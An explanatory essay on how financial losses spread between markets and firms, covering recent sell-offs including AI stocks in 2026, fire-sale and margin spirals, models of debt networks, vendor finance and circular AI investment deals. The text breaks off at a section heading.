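Before the crash of August 2024, investors had spent years borrowing yen at interest rates close to zero and buying assets with higher returns elsewhere. On 31 July the Bank of Japan raised its rate to about 0.25 percent, and two days later the United States published weak employment figures. The yen rose, which made the loans more expensive to repay, and investors rushed to sell the assets and pay off their debts. On Monday 5 August, Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4 percent, its largest one-day percentage fall since October 1987.

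The Nikkei rose 10.2 percent the day after its fall. That Wednesday, a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan said that it would not raise rates while markets were unstable. By 13 August the Nikkei was back above its level on the Friday before the fall, and American shares reached a new record in September.

The other shock hit AI shares on 27 January 2025. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that seemed to match leading American ones at a much lower cost. The technical facts had barely changed since then, but investors now worried that AI developers would need fewer chips. Nvidia, the main supplier of those chips, fell 17 percent and lost nearly $600 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. The S&P 500 set a record within a month, although Nvidia took until June to regain its earlier price.

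In both cases the first day's losses were hundreds of times larger than the French funds of 2007. If shares had kept falling, August 2024 would probably now be a textbook example of a trigger, clearly explained by cheap Japanese money. These shocks may have faded because the Bank of Japan calmed investors, or because cheaper AI turned out to increase demand for chips, but people mostly settled on those explanations after prices had recovered.

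The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the summer of 2026. Axios' *How AI explains recent stock market weirdness* (2026) reports that a shaky first press conference by the new Federal Reserve chairman, Kevin Warsh, helped push up bond yields, and that investors unwound many trades that had been doing well. By early October, American shares were at a record high again.

### The AI sell-off of November 2026

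As AI shares fell a month later, reporters recorded the proposed causes, so we can compare them before one becomes the accepted explanation.

The Dow rose 3 percent on 4 November, the day after the American midterm elections. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq 5.5 percent on 5 November. The worst week ended on Friday 20 November, with the Nasdaq down about 10 percent. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, describe a seven-day losing streak up to that Friday, when the S&P 500 fell another 3.7 percent.

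Shares then rebounded. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) put the Nasdaq at 24,800 on 1 December, slightly above its 5 November close. AI shares fell again on 4 December. With an hour of trading left, the Nasdaq was down 2.4 percent and Nvidia was down 8.1 percent, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

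Stanciuc links the fall in shares on 5 November to voters' support for limits on data centres. The pattern of losses fits this explanation. Chipmakers and cloud companies fell heavily despite good economic news that day, as did GE Vernova, which makes power equipment for data centres. But shares had risen the day before, when investors already knew the main election results. Investors may have needed a day to work out what the results meant for AI.

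The turmoil at Nvidia is the trigger with the best evidence for the week to 20 November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had quit over a personal scandal, and its shares lost 23 percent that week (Croucher, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, 2026). They fell 14 percent on the Friday alone, after reports that regulators were investigating the company's accounts (IANS, *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears*, 2026). On the following Monday, the board reinstated Huang, Nvidia's shares soared, and futures on the whole market rose sharply.

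That is about as close to an experiment as markets offer, but Croucher doubts that one company's crisis could explain such a broad fall. It could if investors feared that Nvidia would stop financing its customers, a concern that Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies described in Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell again on 4 December, when Huang was back in charge.

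**Anthropic's share sale.** The AI developer Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, in the largest such sale ever. Its shares rose 17 percent that day and fell about 9 percent the next. The sale gave investors a reason to reconsider what AI companies were worth, and Morningstar reported that Anthropic's filing listed $900.9 billion of spending commitments. The losing streak had begun on 12 November, a week before the sale, but investors knew the sale was coming and could have sold other AI shares early to raise money for it.

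Bond yields were near 5 percent, and high yields hurt fast-growing companies most because more of their value lies in distant profits. If the required return r rises from 7 to 7.25 percent in the formula D / (r − g), a share with expected growth g of 5 percent loses 11 percent of its value, while one with expected growth of 2 percent loses about 5 percent. However, the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 4.90 to 4.84 percent on 5 November and fell again on 4 December, so rising yields can't have caused the falls in shares on those two days. They may still have made AI shares more vulnerable beforehand, and yields often drop during a sell-off because people move their money into bonds.

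**Doubts about AI revenue.** The clearest evidence is from 4 December. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, had been up 15 percent in Tokyo but ended the day down 7 percent after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets. Evidence from November pointed the other way, as Nvidia's shares fell even though it announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the year before. Wood said there was no compelling evidence yet that AI spending had peaked.

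The order of events is a poor guide to what set off a crash. Investors act on what they expect, so a share sale can affect prices before it takes place. They can also be slow to react, as they seem to have been with DeepSeek. Some of the news may even have resulted from the sell-off, since Nvidia's board brought Huang back after the shares had lost almost a quarter of their value. Reporters also pay more attention when prices drop. *Stock Market Performance in the Media* (2026) found that falls in Germany's DAX index were more likely to make the news than rises.

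So much was happening that a headline could usually be found to explain a fall. If a plausible one appears on one day in three, the chance of finding at least one in any three-day period is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent. Looking at which shares fell also does little to identify the cause, because limits on data centres, higher interest rates and weak AI revenue would all hurt the same companies.

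Nvidia's troubles very probably deepened the fall in the week to 20 November, and the OpenAI report probably contributed on 4 December. The cause of the first big drop, on 5 November, is much less certain. The explanations could also all be true. The analyst Dan Ives called the sell-off a "perfect storm" of several factors, and if it took more than one of them to bring prices down, there was no single trigger.

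### The sandpile

In 1987, the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published a model in which it makes no sense to look for a special trigger. It consists of a grid of cells, each holding up to three grains of sand. Grains land on random cells, one at a time. When a cell reaches four grains, it topples and sends one grain to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that go over the edge of the grid are lost.

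If a three-by-three grid has three grains in every cell and one more grain is dropped on the middle cell, that cell topples, and so do all the others. By the time the pile comes to rest, cells have toppled ten times and 12 of the 28 grains have fallen over the edge. The middle cell is now empty, and another grain dropped on it causes no toppling. The two grains were identical and landed in the same place, so their effects differed only because the state of the pile had changed.

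On a large grid, the pile settles by itself into a state where avalanches of all sizes occur, with small ones common and large ones rare. Bak and his co-authors called this *self-organised criticality*. Someone could work out exactly what the next grain would do if they knew the height of every cell, but not if they knew only the average height.

*Why have asset price properties changed so little in 200 years* (2016) argues that markets, too, hover near a critical point, where small disturbances can cause very large price changes. Its main evidence is that most price jumps occur without any related news. Aubrun and colleagues add that the number of shares that jump together follows a power law, meaning that each time that number doubles, such events become rarer by roughly the same factor. A simple model in which jumps spread from share to share predicts this pattern. Many of the shares that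 jumped together moved in unrelated ways before and afterwards, which would be surprising if they had all been responding to the same news.

This evidence supports contagion between shares, but it doesn't show that a market works like a sandpile. Many different processes produce power laws, and some of the jumps without news had causes that the news feeds missed. There is also no agreed way to measure the market equivalent of grains or cell heights, so nobody can use the model to forecast a crash and check the result.

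The sandpile analogy also leaves out investors' rush to sell before others do and central banks' efforts to support the market. A sandpile that has reached its critical state stays close to it, whereas the risk of a financial crisis is several times higher after a boom in debt and asset prices than in normal times. Even real piles of grain don't always follow the model. When physicists in Norway tested rice in 1996, long grains produced avalanches of all sizes, but rounder grains did not.

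## How forced selling carries losses from one market to another

A loss on one asset can lower the price of another simply because the same indebted investor owns both. If she loses money on the first and has to repay part of her loans, she may sell the second, which pushes its price down even though its underlying value hasn't changed. Economists call this forced selling a *fire sale*.

### The arithmetic

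A fund might hold 60 in mortgage securities and 40 in corporate bonds, financed with 10 of its own capital and 90 of debt. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is 10. If the mortgage securities lose 2, the fund has assets of 98 and capital of 8, and its leverage rises to more than 12. If its lenders won't accept more than 10, it can hold only 80 of assets and has to sell 18, nine times its loss. In general, a fund with leverage L has to sell L − 1 times its loss to bring its leverage back to L.

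Mortgage securities are hard to sell just after a fall, so the fund sells 18 of its corporate bonds. Suppose this lowers their price by 2 percent. A second fund, also with assets of 100 and capital of 10, owns 50 in corporate bonds, 50 in government bonds and no mortgages. It loses 1 and has to sell assets worth 9. If it sells government bonds because they are the easiest to sell, the mortgage loss has spread to a third market. The first fund loses another 0.44 on the corporate bonds it kept and has to sell about 4 more.

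The second round of selling comes to 13, or 72 percent of the first. If every later round shrank at the same rate, a loss of 2 would lead the two funds to sell about 64 in total. But if the first sale had lowered the price by 3 percent instead of 2, the second round would have been 19, more than the first. The selling would then continue until the funds had nothing left to sell or someone with their own money decided to buy. Whether the price falls by 2 percent or 3 depends on how many such buyers there are, and nobody knows that beforehand.

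### Two spirals

The lenders in this example never change their terms, but real lenders often do. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) calls the process above a *loss spiral* and explains how changing terms increase forced selling. In a *margin spiral*, falling prices also lead lenders to demand a larger margin, or haircut, which the borrower has to cover with her own money. If the margin rises from 10 to 12.5 percent, the highest possible leverage falls from 10 to 8. The first fund, with its capital of 8, can then hold only 64 and has to sell 34 instead of 18.

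Lenders set the margin so that a price fall will rarely exceed it, perhaps one time in a hundred. If they knew that a price had dropped only because buyers were scarce, they could safely ask for a smaller margin, since the price would probably recover. Usually they can't tell why the price dropped, so they treat the drop as a sign that the asset has become riskier.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen give an example in which a share last traded at $130 and is now worth $120. Customers want to sell 30 shares, and the only buyers are professional traders with $900 between them. The figures in the table come from the paper's formulas.

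| Share price | Margin per share | Shares customers want to sell | Shares traders can buy with $900 | Shares traders can buy with $750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $30 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| $110 | $37 | 28 | 24 | 20 |
| $100 | $44 | 25 | 20 | 17 |

With $900, the traders have just enough money to buy everything customers want to sell at the fair price. Unlike in an ordinary market, a lower price doesn't increase buying, because lenders raise the margin as the price falls. The amount traders can buy then shrinks faster than the amount customers want to sell. The market can therefore also settle at about $94, where lenders begin to suspect a temporary shortage of buyers and ease their terms. If the traders lose $150 on something else, only the low price remains possible, although a slightly smaller loss might have had no visible effect.

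The model also explains why many markets dry up at once. Traders put their scarce capital wherever it earns most per dollar of margin, so in equilibrium

gap between an asset's value and its price = margin × (φ − 1)

where φ is what one more dollar of capital is worth to the traders. If a spare dollar would earn them 10 cents, φ is 1.1. An asset with a margin of $30 then trades $3 below its value, and one with a margin of $10 trades $1 below. If capital becomes scarcer and φ rises to 1.3, the gaps grow to $9 and $3. Both prices fall together, and the riskier asset falls further, even though nobody has learned anything new about either.

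October 1987 fits this account well. The margin on an S&P 500 futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. Thirteen of the firms responsible for keeping trade going on the New York Stock Exchange had no money left to buy shares by the end of trading on 19 October, and some banks were raising margins on such firms.

Forced selling can hurt careful borrowers too. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had estimated that in a severe crisis the margin on the safest commercial mortgage securities would rise from 2 to 10 percent, and it had arranged many of its loans so that lenders couldn't change the margin for several weeks. Other firms with similar investments lacked this protection. As the spiral worsened in 1998, the fund could no longer finance its positions, and fourteen banks took it over that September.

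### Losses from shared holdings

With data on what each bank owns, it is possible to estimate how much banks would lose from one another's sales. Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2014), in *Vulnerable Banks*, express this loss as a share of all the banks' capital:

V = Σ (aₙ × bₙ × rₙ × γₙ) / E

For each bank n, a is its assets, b is its debt divided by its capital, and r is its initial loss as a share of assets. The product of these three is the amount the bank has to sell. For the fund above, that is 100 × 9 × 0.02, or 18. γ is the loss to all banks for each euro that bank n sells, and E is the banks' total capital.

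To find γ, the three economists assume that sales of €10 billion lower an asset's price by 0.1 percent. If banks own €1 trillion of the asset, they lose €1 billion between them, or 10 cents for each euro sold. The loss per euro sold is larger for assets that banks own more of, and it is 67 cents for corporate loans, of which European banks had €6.7 trillion.

"Vulnerable Banks" applies a formula for losses from forced selling to the 90 largest banks in the European Union, using holdings that regulators published in July 2011. In its scenario, the government bonds of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain lose half their value. The banks lose €381 billion directly, or 40 percent of their capital. Forced selling costs them another 245 percent of their capital.

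Banks can't lose more capital than they have, so the second figure is at best a sign of extreme fragility. It assumes that banks sell part of every asset they own, including loans that hardly anyone would buy in a crisis. If they can sell only government bonds, the loss from forced selling drops to 23 percent of capital. The estimate thus changes tenfold depending on what banks would sell, which forecasters don't know.

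The ranking of banks is probably more useful than the totals. A bank's direct loss was only weakly related to how much it would lose from other banks' sales (the rank correlation was 0.17). The biggest banks were not always the most dangerous to others. HSBC, the largest, was not among the ten most dangerous, while the much smaller Spanish bank Bankia ranked sixth. Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar also tested what would happen if regulators merged the 20 most exposed banks with the six that owned none of the bonds. This increased the loss by 20 percent of total capital, because the healthy banks' assets would then be sold too.

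There is some evidence that investors worried about such losses. European bank shares fell by 28 percent on average between the end of 2009 and July 2011, and they fell further at banks more exposed to others' selling, even after allowing for direct losses. But only 49 banks had usable share prices, and this exposure on its own explained just 9 percent of the differences in how far their shares fell. In the United States, banks that scored higher on a version of the measure in late 2004 later received more government capital during the crisis. A score calculated four years ahead can help a regulator decide which banks to strengthen, but it doesn't show when a crisis will happen.

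### Share funds in August 2007

Some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States lost large sums in the week of 6 August 2007, while the S&P 500 ended the week slightly higher. These were quantitative funds, which use computer models to buy shares that look cheap and bet against similar ones that look expensive. Their returns shouldn't depend much on whether the overall market rises or falls. A Highbridge fund was down 18 percent for the month by Wednesday, and one run by Goldman Sachs lost more than 30 percent in a week.

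*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that one or more large investors with similar holdings had to sell quickly. The speed of the selling pointed to a firm with several lines of business, perhaps one whose lenders had demanded more collateral. If the firm had lost money on mortgages, it may have sold shares because they were easy to sell. Other funds held the same positions, so they also lost money, and they added to the losses when they cut those positions.

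Khandani and Lo could not observe who sold first, so they relied on indirect evidence. They simulated a simple strategy of buying the previous day's losers and betting against its winners. Without borrowing, the strategy lost about 7 percent from Tuesday to Thursday and regained nearly 6 percent on Friday. We would expect such a fast rebound once forced sellers have finished, but it would be odd if the shares had really become less valuable. Pedersen (2009), in *When Everyone Runs for the Exit*, compares the returns of a similar strategy that August with the path his model predicts when many investors try to exit their positions at once.

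In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to look for the moment it began. Their simulations suggest a burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and another on Monday 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. Both began with financial shares and some other groups of shares. They also infer that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew some of their money starting on 8 August. If this timing is right, share funds were already in trouble three days before BNP Paribas closed its funds to withdrawals.

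### British pension funds in September 2022

Even government bonds, which are supposed to be the safest investment, can cause forced selling if people buy them with borrowed money. British pension funds have to pay pensions for decades, and the present cost of those promises rises when interest rates fall. To protect themselves against this, many had borrowed to hold more long-term British government bonds, called gilts, than they could otherwise afford, partly through *liability-driven investment* funds.

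On 23 September 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year gilts rose from about 3.8 percent on 22 September to just over 5 percent on 28 September. A 30-year bond that pays 3.8 percent a year loses about 18 percent of its value when yields reach 5 percent. A fund with a leverage of 3 that held only such bonds would lose 55 percent of its capital, and would have to sell 45 percent of its bonds to bring its leverage back to 3.

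The alternative was for pension funds to pay in more cash. Most were not at risk of insolvency, since higher yields had also reduced the present value of the pensions they owed. But many smaller ones invested through pooled funds, whose managers couldn't collect cash from all of them in a day or two. So the funds sold gilts, yields rose further, and lenders asked for still more collateral. Pension funds also raised cash by selling corporate bonds and packaged company loans, some of them American, so the British budget announcement lowered prices in markets unrelated to British taxes.

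The Bank of England announced on 28 September that it would buy long-term gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point that day. The government hadn't changed its tax plans, so forced selling, and the fear of more, probably accounted for much of the earlier rise in yields. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 working days. That was small in a market worth around £2 trillion, but the Bank was buying with its own money, and the market had lacked such a buyer during the spiral.

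### French government bonds in autumn 2026

A similar episode began in France in October 2026. At the start of the month, the fiscal watchdog criticised the government's budget as too optimistic. On 2 October, the gap between French and German ten-year yields reached 1.54 percentage points, the widest since 2011, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund trade unwinds amplify French bond market rout* (2026). Several hedge funds had reportedly bet on the difference between French yields and the interest rates on swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed for variable interest. The funds had done well until prices fell, then rushed to close their positions. Reuters' *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026) reported that by 22 October the gap was 1.74 points and the French yield had touched its highest level since 2002.

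Some bond trades use much more leverage than the examples above. In May the European Central Bank put leverage at roughly 25 for hedge funds that exploit small price differences between government bonds and futures (Hedgeweek's *ECB flags hedge fund leverage as potential threat to European bond market stability*). At that level, a loss of 1 percent of assets forces a fund to sell almost a quarter of what it owns.

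It is hard to know how much of the fall in French bonds came from forced selling. Marion Le Morhedec, a fund manager at Fidelity International, thought hedge funds could explain about half of the change in the gap between French and German yields, but this is one person's estimate. *Why is the French Debt Sell-Off so Bad?* (Brooks, 2026) points to a broader group of foreign investors, who had bought a lot of French debt over the summer and were now selling it. France also had a real problem with its public finances, along with street protests and an approaching presidential election.

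The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) found that spillovers from French bonds to other markets had been limited, and that British gilts were trading normally. An observer in October might reasonably have expected trouble next in Italy and Spain, because Brooks noted that foreigners had bought heavily there that summer too.

The main difference from 2022 was probably that lenders stayed calm. Hedge funds finance their bonds with repo loans, which normally reduce forced selling because they let investors raise cash without giving up their bonds (Banque de France, 2026). Hedgeweek's *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off* (2026) put the French repo rate in mid-October at about 0.12 percentage points above the central bank's deposit rate, only slightly more than usual. The funds were in a loss spiral without a margin spiral. A margin spiral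 could have started if rating agencies had cut France's rating far enough for some lenders to refuse its bonds as collateral.

### When markets fall together

The usual way to look for contagion is to check whether markets become more closely correlated in a crisis. They nearly always do, but this can happen even if the links between them haven't changed.

Suppose that whenever market A moves by 1 percent, market B moves by half a percent, plus random movements of its own. On normal days, A's movements and B's own movements both have a standard deviation of 1 percent, and the correlation between the two markets is 0.45. Then a crisis quadruples the standard deviation of A's movements. B responds to A exactly as before, but A now accounts for most of B's movement, so the correlation rises to 0.89. Someone who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the markets had become much more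 closely linked.

Forbes and Rigobon (2002), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, correct for this with

ρ = ρ_c / √(1 + δ × (1 − ρ_c²))

where ρ_c is the correlation measured in the crisis and δ is the proportional increase in the variance of the market where the trouble began. In the example, the variance rises sixteenfold, so δ is 15. The formula turns 0.89 back into 0.45, as it should.

They applied the correction to the crash of 1987, the Mexican devaluation of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997. The uncorrected tests found contagion in several countries each time (Forbes and Rigobon, 1999, an earlier version of the paper), but the corrected tests found almost none, because the markets that fell together had always been closely linked.

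Other economists think the correction goes too far. Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia argue in *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence* that the answer depends on how much of a market's extra volatility is purely local. Local turmoil in Hong Kong makes its share prices more volatile without moving prices elsewhere, which should lower the correlation with other markets. If the correlation stays the same anyway, the links may have become stronger. Using figures for local shocks that they consider plausible, they found contagion from Hong Kong's October 1997 crash in 5 of 17 countries.

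Rigobon (2016), in *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, has since described further difficulties that affect many other methods too. Markets influence each other, and they may be responding to news that the researcher hasn't measured. The dispute is also partly about words. Bekaert, Harvey and Ng (2005), in *Market Integration and Contagion*, note that economists have no agreed definition of contagion. Forbes and Rigobon use the word only for links that become stronger after a shock. If it means any spread of losses through links between markets, interdependence is one form of it, and their finding is useful to forecasters because links that exist in calm times can be measured before a crisis.

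Forbes and Rigobon's approach works less well for forced selling. They compared the share markets of whole countries, which have many lasting links, such as trade. Two assets may be linked only because the same indebted funds own them, and that link has little effect on prices until the funds have to sell. A test based on national share indices would have missed the August 2007 episode.

### Who owns what

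To predict which market a loss will reach next, a forecaster needs to know who owns what with borrowed money. The calculations for European banks were possible only because regulators had published each bank's holdings. Hedge funds disclose much less, and some don't explain how they make money even to their own investors, according to Reuters. The International Monetary Fund put hedge funds' gross assets at about $13 trillion in early 2026, up from $4 trillion in 2013, as reported in HedgeCo's *Bank of England's Breeden Warned Hedge Funds' Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover Risk* (2026).

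The banks that lend to these funds know more, but each may see only its own share of a fund's positions. In 2024 the ECB found that five banks accounted for 64 percent of euro-area banks' repo exposure to hedge funds, and warned that even those banks might not know a fund's total positions. Central banks can demand some of this information, but the Bank of England cited "market intelligence" for the role of hedge funds in the French sell-off, which largely means what people in the market tell it. Even a complete list of every fund's holdings would not show which ones its manager would sell first.

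## How unpaid debts and broken contracts spread losses between companies

Forced selling pushes down prices, which can hurt firms that have never dealt with one another. Losses also spread directly through contracts. A company that isn't paid may be unable to pay its own suppliers and lenders, and if the defaulter was also a customer, the company loses future sales. Tracing these losses requires knowing who owes what to whom and how much each firm can lose before it stops paying.

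### Working out who can pay

When many firms owe one another money, what each can pay depends on what the others pay it. In *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001), Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published a method for finding payments that are consistent with all the debts at once. No firm pays more than it has. A firm that can't pay in full gives its creditors everything before its owners keep anything, and it divides the money in proportion to what it owes each creditor. In symbols, firm i pays

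pᵢ = min(dᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ × pⱼ)

where dᵢ is its total debt, eᵢ is its own cash and other assets, and aⱼᵢ is the share of firm j's debt that is owed to firm i. Eisenberg and Noe proved that such a set of payments always exists. There is only one if, for example, every firm has some assets of its own.

In a simple example of how losses spread, an AI developer owes a cloud provider 100. The provider has 15 in cash and owes a lender 90. The lender has 5 and owes its own funders 80.

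If the developer can raise only 50, it pays 50, and the calculation starts by assuming that everybody else pays in full. The provider then has only 65 of the 90 it owes, so it pays 65. That leaves the lender with 70, which isn't enough to pay its funders 80. Each round of the calculation either finds another failure or ends the search, so there can't be more rounds than firms.

| Developer pays (owes 100) | Provider pays (owes 90) | Lender pays (owes 80) | Who else fails |
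|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 80 | Nobody |
| 75 | 90 | 80 | Nobody |
| 74 | 89 | 80 | Provider |
| 60 | 75 | 80 | Provider |
| 59 | 74 | 79 | Provider and lender |
| 50 | 65 | 70 | Provider and lender |

When the developer's revenue is near 60, one unit more or less can determine whether the lender survives. Even an analyst with copies of all three contracts might be able to forecast that revenue only to within 10 units. If she forecasts 65, and every value from 55 to 75 is equally likely, the lender has a one in four chance of failing.

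At 59, though, the funders lose only 1 out of 80, because the provider's and lender's capital absorbs the rest of the loss and the method passes losses on without adding to them. In practice, a failure usually destroys value, because lawyers have to be paid, customers leave and half-finished buildings sell cheaply. Chris Rogers and Luitgard Veraart added such costs to the method in 2013.

If a failed firm can pay out only 80 percent of what it has, the chain becomes much more dangerous. With revenue of 75, the provider and lender both survive. If revenue is one unit lower, at 74, the provider fails and pays out only 71 of the 89 it has. That leaves the lender with 76, so it fails too, and the funders get 61, a loss of 19.

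### Dense and sparse networks

Real debts form networks, and economists have studied whether more links make a network safer. In *Financial Contagion* (2000), Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale modelled banks in four regions that held deposits with one another as protection against local shortages of cash. If each region's banks held deposits in only one neighbouring region, an unexpected shortage in one region could bring down banks in all four. If they spread their deposits over all the other regions, each took a smaller loss and the system could survive.

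Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) that dense links between financial institutions absorb small shocks but spread large ones.

Suppose four banks each have capital of 5. One fails and leaves some of its debts to the others unpaid, and any bank that fails as a result passes on the losses its capital couldn't absorb. The table shows how many of the other three fail.

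| Unpaid debts of the first bank | Each bank owes one neighbour, in a ring | Each bank owes all the others | Two separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

When three banks share a loss of 12, they lose 4 each and survive. If the loss is 16, they lose 5.33 each and all fail. If the banks are instead linked in separate pairs, at most one more bank fails, because the remaining loss falls on that pair's depositors and other outside creditors. Those creditors are worse off, but half of the banking system is unaffected.

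Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia found a similar pattern in a much larger network in *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2010). They simulated 1,000 banks linked at random. Each had capital equal to 4 percent of its assets and had lent 20 percent of its assets to other banks. Lenders recovered nothing from a failed borrower. A bank with two borrowers would lose 10 percent of its assets if one failed, more than its capital. A bank with ten borrowers would lose only 2 percent and survive, unless several failed together.

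Widespread contagion therefore became rarer as banks had more links, but it spread to more of them when it did occur. With an average of about eight links, it broke out in around five of 1,000 simulations, and every bank failed in those cases. Gai and Kapadia called such systems "robust-yet-fragile". A regulator who had seen the network survive a hundred failures would have learned very little about the next one, because the outcome could depend on which bank was hit.

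### Why defaults alone seldom spread far

These simulations show that unpaid debts can bring down a whole system. Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young asked how likely that is in *How Likely Is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (2015), and their answer is fairly reassuring. They don't need a map of all the debts. For each firm, they use its assets outside the network c, its capital w, and the share β of its debts that it owes to other financial firms. The most it can cost those firms is

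β × (c − w)

A bank with outside assets of 100, capital of 10 and a β of 0.3 could impose losses of at most 27 on the other firms, even if all those assets became worthless. So its losses alone can't bring down any group of firms with combined capital of more than 27. If it lost 20 in a terrible year, it would pass on only 3.

They also compared the expected losses of a network with those of the same firms without links. If each firm has a 1 percent chance of failing through its own losses, and none owes more than half of its debts to other financial firms, the links add at most 2 percent to expected losses under fairly general assumptions about the shocks. Most of the losses in this calculation come from the firms' own investments.

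According to Glasserman and Young, contagion is a greater danger when the first firm to fail is large, has high leverage and has borrowed heavily from smaller firms. They also point to bankruptcy costs, which add to losses as in the chain above, and to a loss of confidence, which can cause losses before anyone misses a payment.

If the developer in the chain pays 80, the provider can still pay its debts, but its capital falls from 25 to 5. The lender might reasonably decide that its claim of 90 is now worth only 80. The lender's capital then falls from 15 to 5, although it has received every payment on time, and its funders may start to worry about it. Under the Eisenberg and Noe method, the lender would have no loss.

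### Suppliers who lend to their customers

*Vendor finance* is money that a supplier lends to, or invests in, its own customer, who spends it on the supplier's products. It is an ordinary way to sell expensive equipment. A supplier often understands the equipment better than a bank does and can resell it more easily if the customer fails. The danger is that the supplier's sales and its loans depend on the same customer.

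A manufacturer that spends 60 making equipment and sells it for 100 reports a profit of 40. If it lent the customer 80 of the price, it has received only 20 in cash, which is 40 less than it spent. If the customer then fails and the manufacturer recovers only 10 of the loan, the profit of 40 becomes a loss of 30. The manufacturer also has to find another buyer for next year's equipment, when similar customers are probably failing too.

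Telecom equipment makers lost money on loans to their customers between 1999 and 2002. Dozens of new phone and internet companies were building networks in the United States, and many had little revenue. Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, competed for their orders partly by offering credit. By September 2000, its loan commitments and guarantees to customers totaled about $8.1 billion, roughly a quarter of its annual sales, though customers had drawn only part of this. Its Canadian rival Nortel had about $1.4 billion of customer loans outstanding at the end of 2000.

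Lucent had promised to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which offered phone and internet services by radio. American courts later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could record the sales. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend about $90 million more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy owing Lucent about $700 million.

Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad customer debts over its 2001 and 2002 financial years, and Nortel set aside hundreds of millions of dollars in 2001. Lost sales hurt them more than the bad debts did. Lucent's annual revenue fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to about $12 billion in 2002, partly because even customers who had never borrowed from it stopped building networks.

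Vendor finance made the boom look stronger than it was, since equipment makers reported sales they had partly financed themselves. But the telecom bust did not cause a banking crisis. When WorldCom, a giant phone company, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, it was the largest American bankruptcy up to that time. Its lenders took heavy losses, but no general panic followed. A chain of unpaid debts can therefore ruin an industry and many of its investors while the banks survive, as Glasserman and Young's results would lead us to expect.

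### Circular deals in the AI boom

In the AI industry, suppliers more often buy shares in their customers than lend to them. *I. Progress and peril* (BIS, 2026), the opening chapter of the Bank for International Settlements' June report, describes the usual arrangement. Chip makers and *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud companies, buy stakes in AI developers or in *neoclouds*, younger companies that rent out AI chips. In return, the developer or neocloud commits to buying chips or computing power for several years. People call this *circular financing* because some of the money returns to the investor as revenue.

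*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October review of 14 AI deals made since 2023. The deals exchanged about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. The firms receiving the money owed about $320 billion of the debt, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026).

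On these figures, investment and debt at the receiving firms total about $620 billion. Spending all of it would cover only 44 percent of the promised purchases. The rest has to come from customers or new investors.

The IMF's main worry is "wrong-way risk", in which an investor's stake in a customer loses value just when the customer becomes less able to pay for its orders. Suppose that, in the chain above, the provider's 15 is in shares of the developer instead of cash. If the developer can't pay its debts in full, those shares are worthless, so the provider has only what the developer pays it.

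| | Provider holds 15 in cash | Provider holds 15 in the developer's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Provider fails if the developer pays less than | 75 | 90 |
| Lender fails if the developer pays less than | 60 | 75 |

In good times, the provider's accounts would look the same whichever kind of asset it owned, and the lender might not know which kind it was. The biggest investors in these deals are far richer than the provider in the example. Alphabet or Microsoft could lose a large investment and still pay its debts.

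Guarantees create a similar link. Citing the Federal Reserve's November review, 樊 reports that makers of graphics chips often promise lenders a minimum resale value for chips used as collateral. This helps small companies borrow to buy chips. But if demand for computing collapsed, the chip maker would have to honour those promises when its own sales were falling and used chips were cheap.

Circular deals also make intrinsic demand "hard to gauge", as the ECB warned in November. It added that ownership links and mutual commitments between the companies keep the financing opaque. A chip sale shows that people value the developer's product if the developer pays with money from its users, but if the chip maker supplied the money, the sale shows only that the chip maker expects people to value the product later.

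That expectation may be right. Shares are also a safer form of vendor finance than Lucent's loans in one respect, because a struggling customer doesn't have to repay the money, so the investor can lose it without forcing the customer into bankruptcy. This applies to less of the AI boom than it once did, since the 14 deals involved about twice as much debt as shares.

### Contracts that someone can leave

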